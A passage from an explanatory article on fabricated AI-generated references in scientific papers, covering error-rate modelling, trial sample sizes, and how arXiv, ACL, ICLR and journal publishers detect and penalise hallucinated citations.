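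Both figures are relative changes, so a 27% rise from a low starting rate would still leave most citations unopened. As users gained experience with Asta, requests to find a citation or evidence also rose, from 6.3% of first queries to 9.7% of queries after the tenth. One user pasted in a statement about malnutrition, already credited to the World Health Organization, and asked for the source.

### Why a model's error rate is not a paper's error rate

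Suppose a tool supplies a share u of a paper's references, a share e of those are fabricated, and the author removes a share c of the fabricated ones. The share of fabricated references left in the manuscript is then roughly

u × e × (1 − c)

Without search, GPT-5.5 fabricated 14.5% of its references in the biomedical test. If an author takes a tenth of a reference list from it and removes nine in ten of the fabrications, about 0.15% of the list is still fabricated, or one reference in 700. If another author takes half the list from the same model and removes half the fabrications, the rate is 25 times as high, at 3.6%, or one or two references in a list of 40.

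Average values for u and c would not solve the problem, because the people who rely most on a tool may check least. If half of all authors took 20% of their references from GPT-5.5 and checked none of them, while the other half took none but would have caught every fabrication, the averages would be 10% for u and 50% for c. Those averages give a fabrication rate of 0.7%, which is half the true rate across all the papers.

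The formula also leaves out what the author would have done without the tool. Authors already make serious misattributions in about 8% of citations in medicine. A tool that adds a few errors could still improve a paper if it prevents enough of the author's own, but it could make a careful author's paper worse.

### The trial that would measure it

A randomised trial could measure all of this at once. Researchers would randomly assign writers to work with or without a particular tool, and give both groups the same bibliographic databases and reference manager. Random assignment would prevent the problem in the COVID-19 comparison, where the more experienced writer worked without AI.

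Each person would write on a topic in their own field and record their hours, including time spent on revisions and on searching for papers that turned out not to exist. The organisers would put all the reference lists into one format and remove any links that reveal the use of a chatbot. Assessors who did not know which group a manuscript came from would then score every reference for whether the work exists and whether its details are accurate, and every citation for whether the source supports the sentence.

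Some problems would remain. Most researchers already use AI, so some of the unaided group might use it anyway, which would make the two groups look more alike. People who know someone will check their references may take more care than usual. The company could also replace the model being tested before a long trial ends.

The trial would have to be large, because fabricated references are rare. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of references needed in each group is

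n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 references in each group, which is 117 papers at 40 references a paper.

This assumes that each reference is independent of the others in its paper, which is unlikely, since an author who accepts one fabricated reference without checking may accept several. A within-paper correlation, ρ, describes this clustering. It is 0 if references in the same paper are no more alike than references in different papers, and 1 if each paper's references are either all fabricated or all real. With m references in each paper, the required number grows by a factor of

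1 + (m − 1)ρ

If m is 40 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 4.9, and the trial needs about 570 papers in each group. The true value of ρ is uncertain. Most affected papers in *GhostCite*'s audit had only one invalid citation, which suggests weak clustering. But one paper had nine, and the worst paper in the *Lancet* audit had 18 fabrications among 30 checked references. The table shows how much the assumptions matter.

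| Difference to detect | ρ | Papers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% of references fabricated | 0 | 117 |
| 1% or 0.5% of references fabricated | 0.1 | 570 |
| 1% or 0.5% of references fabricated | 0.3 | 1,480 |
| 0.27% or 0.135% of references fabricated | 0.1 | 2,130 |
| 8% or 4% of citations seriously wrong | 0.1 | 67 |

The fourth row starts from the fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. Few organisations could run a trial of that size if every writer produced a full review. Even 570 papers in each group would take about 119,000 hours, based on the times Egan and colleagues recorded.

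Shorter tasks would reduce the number of references needed. With ten references per manuscript and ρ still at 0.1, the factor falls to 1.9. Each group would then need about 890 manuscripts, with 8,900 references instead of 22,900, to tell 1% from 0.5%.

Serious misattribution is much more common than fabrication, so a trial with about 67 papers in each group could detect a halving of its rate. Assessors would have to check about 2,700 citations in each group against their sources. A trial of that size could realistically show whether a tool makes citations more or less reliable, but it would be too small to detect a fall in fabricated references from 1% to 0.5%.

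## Who answers for a fabricated reference in print?

Authors are responsible for fabricated references in their papers, whichever tool wrote them. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, holds authors fully responsible for AI-generated material in their papers and expects them to check it, as 李 and 梅 explain in *谁的锅？* (2026). The programme chairs of ACL 2026, a leading computational linguistics conference, also write that a nonexistent reference violates the conference's ethics policy whether a person or a language model produced it. According to Naddaf and Quill in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026), most publishers also require authors to disclose their use of AI, but they differ on which uses authors must disclose.

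The rule has little effect unless someone looks for fabricated references and acts on them. In 2026 several organisations began to do both more strictly.

### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who post a language model's output without checking it. If a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" of this, arXiv would ban its authors for a year and afterwards take their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted them. His examples of such evidence included hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary.

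Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had punished other violations before but had no standard penalty for careless use of AI. arXiv publicised the new penalty as a deterrent, and authors can appeal.

In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026). After a suspension, only some authors have to get their papers through peer review first, and the requirement typically ends after three papers. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect submissions, and readers can report papers it misses.

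All co-authors normally share responsibility, provided they agreed to be listed. This gives each of them a reason to check the reference list, but a statistician who never saw the list could be barred from posting to arXiv for a year. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations of thousands of people and lets the collaboration find and punish the member responsible, though arXiv may suspend that person too.

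### Rejection after acceptance

While checking the final versions of accepted papers, the ACL chairs found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. An automated system had flagged suspect citations, and senior members of the programme committee reviewed each one. The chairs rejected all the affected papers, although some authors might already have made travel plans. The association's executive later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could not get back into the conference just by correcting their reference lists.

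The organisers of ICLR 2026 checked references while papers were still under review. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for them and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The chairs told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many that was.

### What publishers check

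Frontiers uses its own AI tool to check incoming manuscripts for irrelevant, retracted and invented references. The tool flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some turn out to be harmless. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with a tool from Grounded AI. 李 and 梅 report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already use automated checks, and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for verifying references. PLOS told Retraction Watch in May that it was still exploring its options.

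Publishers also respond differently when they find a fabricated reference in a submission.

| Publisher | Stated response |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author, but usually rejects it if the bad references are more than a small share or seriously affect the manuscript |
| Sage | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and there is no sign of wider misconduct |
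| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |

Individual editors can be stricter than their publisher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a Taylor & Francis journal on political economy, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references. She finds suspicious entries with plagiarism software, checks them by hand, and bars the authors from resubmitting the work.

Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, says the company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill infer that publishers catch many of these citations before publication. But the company sells the tool, and the submissions and published papers were different sets. When Zhao and colleagues followed the same papers from preprint to journal, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. Both findings could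 be true if editors mostly remove fabricated references by rejecting whole manuscripts, often for other faults, and seldom correct the reference lists in papers they accept.

### A retraction over formatted references

On 6 July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary about immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. Two researchers, at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, had published it in September 2025. According to 李 and 梅, the editors noticed citations they could not verify. The researchers explained they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the results before submission. Most of the commentary's more than ten references matched nothing in public databases.

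This conversion looks clerical, and a lookup program such as clibib can do it without a language model. But a PubMed number doesn't indicate the paper's title or authors, so a model that doesn't look it up can only guess, as Copilot probably did here.

The authors presumably started with the numbers of real papers, so their sentences may have had good sources that readers could no longer identify. They were still responsible for checking the list, and they would have found the problem by opening a few references.

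The case doesn't show whether PNAS would have retracted the commentary for the references alone, because the authors had also used AI to generate a figure. The journal does not allow this unless the software is the subject of the research.

### Retraction or correction

Other journals have mostly retracted papers with many false references or further problems. Tay notes that Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by a high-school student who had used AI to find and interpret sources, and the journal also reported evidence of manipulated peer review. In November, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its education journals, who could not explain the fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors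 for fake references* (2026).

The *International Dental Journal* issued only a correction for a paper with one bad reference. The reference resembled a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, but it named *Nature* as the journal and had a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author said that a chatbot's suggestion had been included by mistake during drafting and did not affect the conclusions.

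Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of journals in the JAMA group, would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, they argue that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper when they sign it. They also expect retractions to make other authors check their references more carefully.

Dietterich also argues that if authors have missed something as simple as a nonexistent reference, readers can't trust that they checked the rest. Zhao and colleagues did find that fabricated references were more common in the manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, but a difference between groups is weak evidence that any one paper's results are wrong.

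David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision to retract should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz agrees, and would retract the urinary surgery paper because its 18 fabricated references are central to it. He considers a public correction more proportionate for one or two references that have little to do with the main findings. In his audit, 91% of the affected papers, roughly 2,550, had only one or two fabricated references, and automatic retraction would remove them all.

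Treating misattribution more leniently would also be hard to justify. About 8% of medical citations are seriously wrong. If the errors were independent, a paper with 40 citations would have a 96% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.92⁴⁰), so retracting papers for misattribution would mean retracting nearly every paper of that length, which journals don't do. Bauchner and Rivara could reply that an author can misread a real source but can't have read one that doesn't exist. The distinction is usually fair, though the PNAS authors may well have read the papers whose numbers they gave to Copilot.

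Resnik's approach can also lead to severe penalties. He and Mohammad Hosseini argue that when nonexistent references in a review or a study of citations directly support the findings, they amount to fabricated data and are research misconduct. Renee Hoch, PLOS's head of publication ethics, points out that misconduct requires intent and that universities decide whether it occurred. A journal can correct or retract a paper without settling that question. Hosseini thinks it must at least publish a correction, even when the findings are unaffected.

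The proportionate approach is better for published papers, because retracting sound results over an incidental reference deprives readers of those results. But it works only if journals publish the corrections. When Topaz and colleagues completed their audit in February 2026, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, all but about 45. Many of the papers were recent, and publishers may not have known about the references. Even the PNAS retraction came nine months after publication.

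Correcting the paper doesn't notify the people named in the invented references. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* contacted them directly, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). One of them, Sarah Richardson, was surprised to learn of a hallucinated citation to her work.

### False alarms and minor slips

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares a hallucinated reference to a speeding offence, which shouldn't bring the death penalty. He told Times Higher Education (*Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*) that people should think less of the authors, but that such a mistake doesn't make someone a failed or deceptive scholar. Topaz's experience with his own commentary supports Miller's view. One false reference got past Topaz's checks, and it could have earned him a ban if he had submitted the manuscript to arXiv.

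A penalty can also fall on someone who has done nothing wrong. Of more than 4,000 publications, Naddaf and Quill's team checked the 100 that Grounded AI's tool had rated most suspicious. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that the suspicious references in 22 were genuine, and could not settle the other 13. Some of those 13 cited non-English regional journals, so a rule that treats "not found" as "fabricated" would be particularly unfair to authors who cite them.

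A human check removes many of these errors, but not all. The *GhostCite* team checked its flags by hand and still listed as invalid a 1962 Russian game theory paper that is almost certainly real. Seven papers cited it, and one email to their authors would probably have cleared up the mistake.

Before imposing a penalty, an editor should therefore search several databases and the cited journal's own archive, then ask the authors for a copy of the work or an explanation. This takes little effort for honest authors, who can usually send the paper if it exists. Springer Nature already makes some allowance for explanations by correcting a published paper if the authors can document what went wrong, for example with a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. The ACL chairs describe a careful human check, but their statement does not mention asking authors to respond before the rejections.

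The editor also has to separate fabrications from metadata errors, which need only a correction. Tay points out that a slightly wrong year usually comes from a faulty database record.

The standard of proof should rise with the penalty. Returning a manuscript with a query delays it by a few days, so a single unexplained flag can be enough. A year's ban or a retraction can damage a career, so it should require both a person's failed search for the reference and an unsatisfactory answer from the authors.

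### Do the rules change what authors do?

Nobody has yet measured whether these penalties reduce the number of fabricated references. The ACL case suggests that a rule and some enforcement are not enough. Reviewers had found many nonexistent references and the organisers had rejected those submissions, but more than 100 accepted papers still contained such references.

Submissions to arXiv grew despite the ban. Authors posted about 40,000 preprints in September 2026, up from about 30,000 a month from March to July, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site. Sigurðsson blames the surge mainly on low-quality AI-generated papers, and since 1 October arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month. However, the share of papers with fabricated references could have fallen while the total rose.

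How well bans work depends partly on how many people are responsible. The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature that informal evidence suggests a few people produce much of the AI-generated junk. If so, banning them could help a great deal. But fabricated references seem to come from a wider group, so the threat of a ban would have to persuade many ordinary authors to check their reference lists.

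Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, argues that banned authors can publish elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this is no reason for arXiv to accept their work. A fair test of the ban would compare fabrication rates before and after May 2026, both on arXiv and on a preprint server that kept its old rules. It would also track the papers that suspended authors post on other sites.
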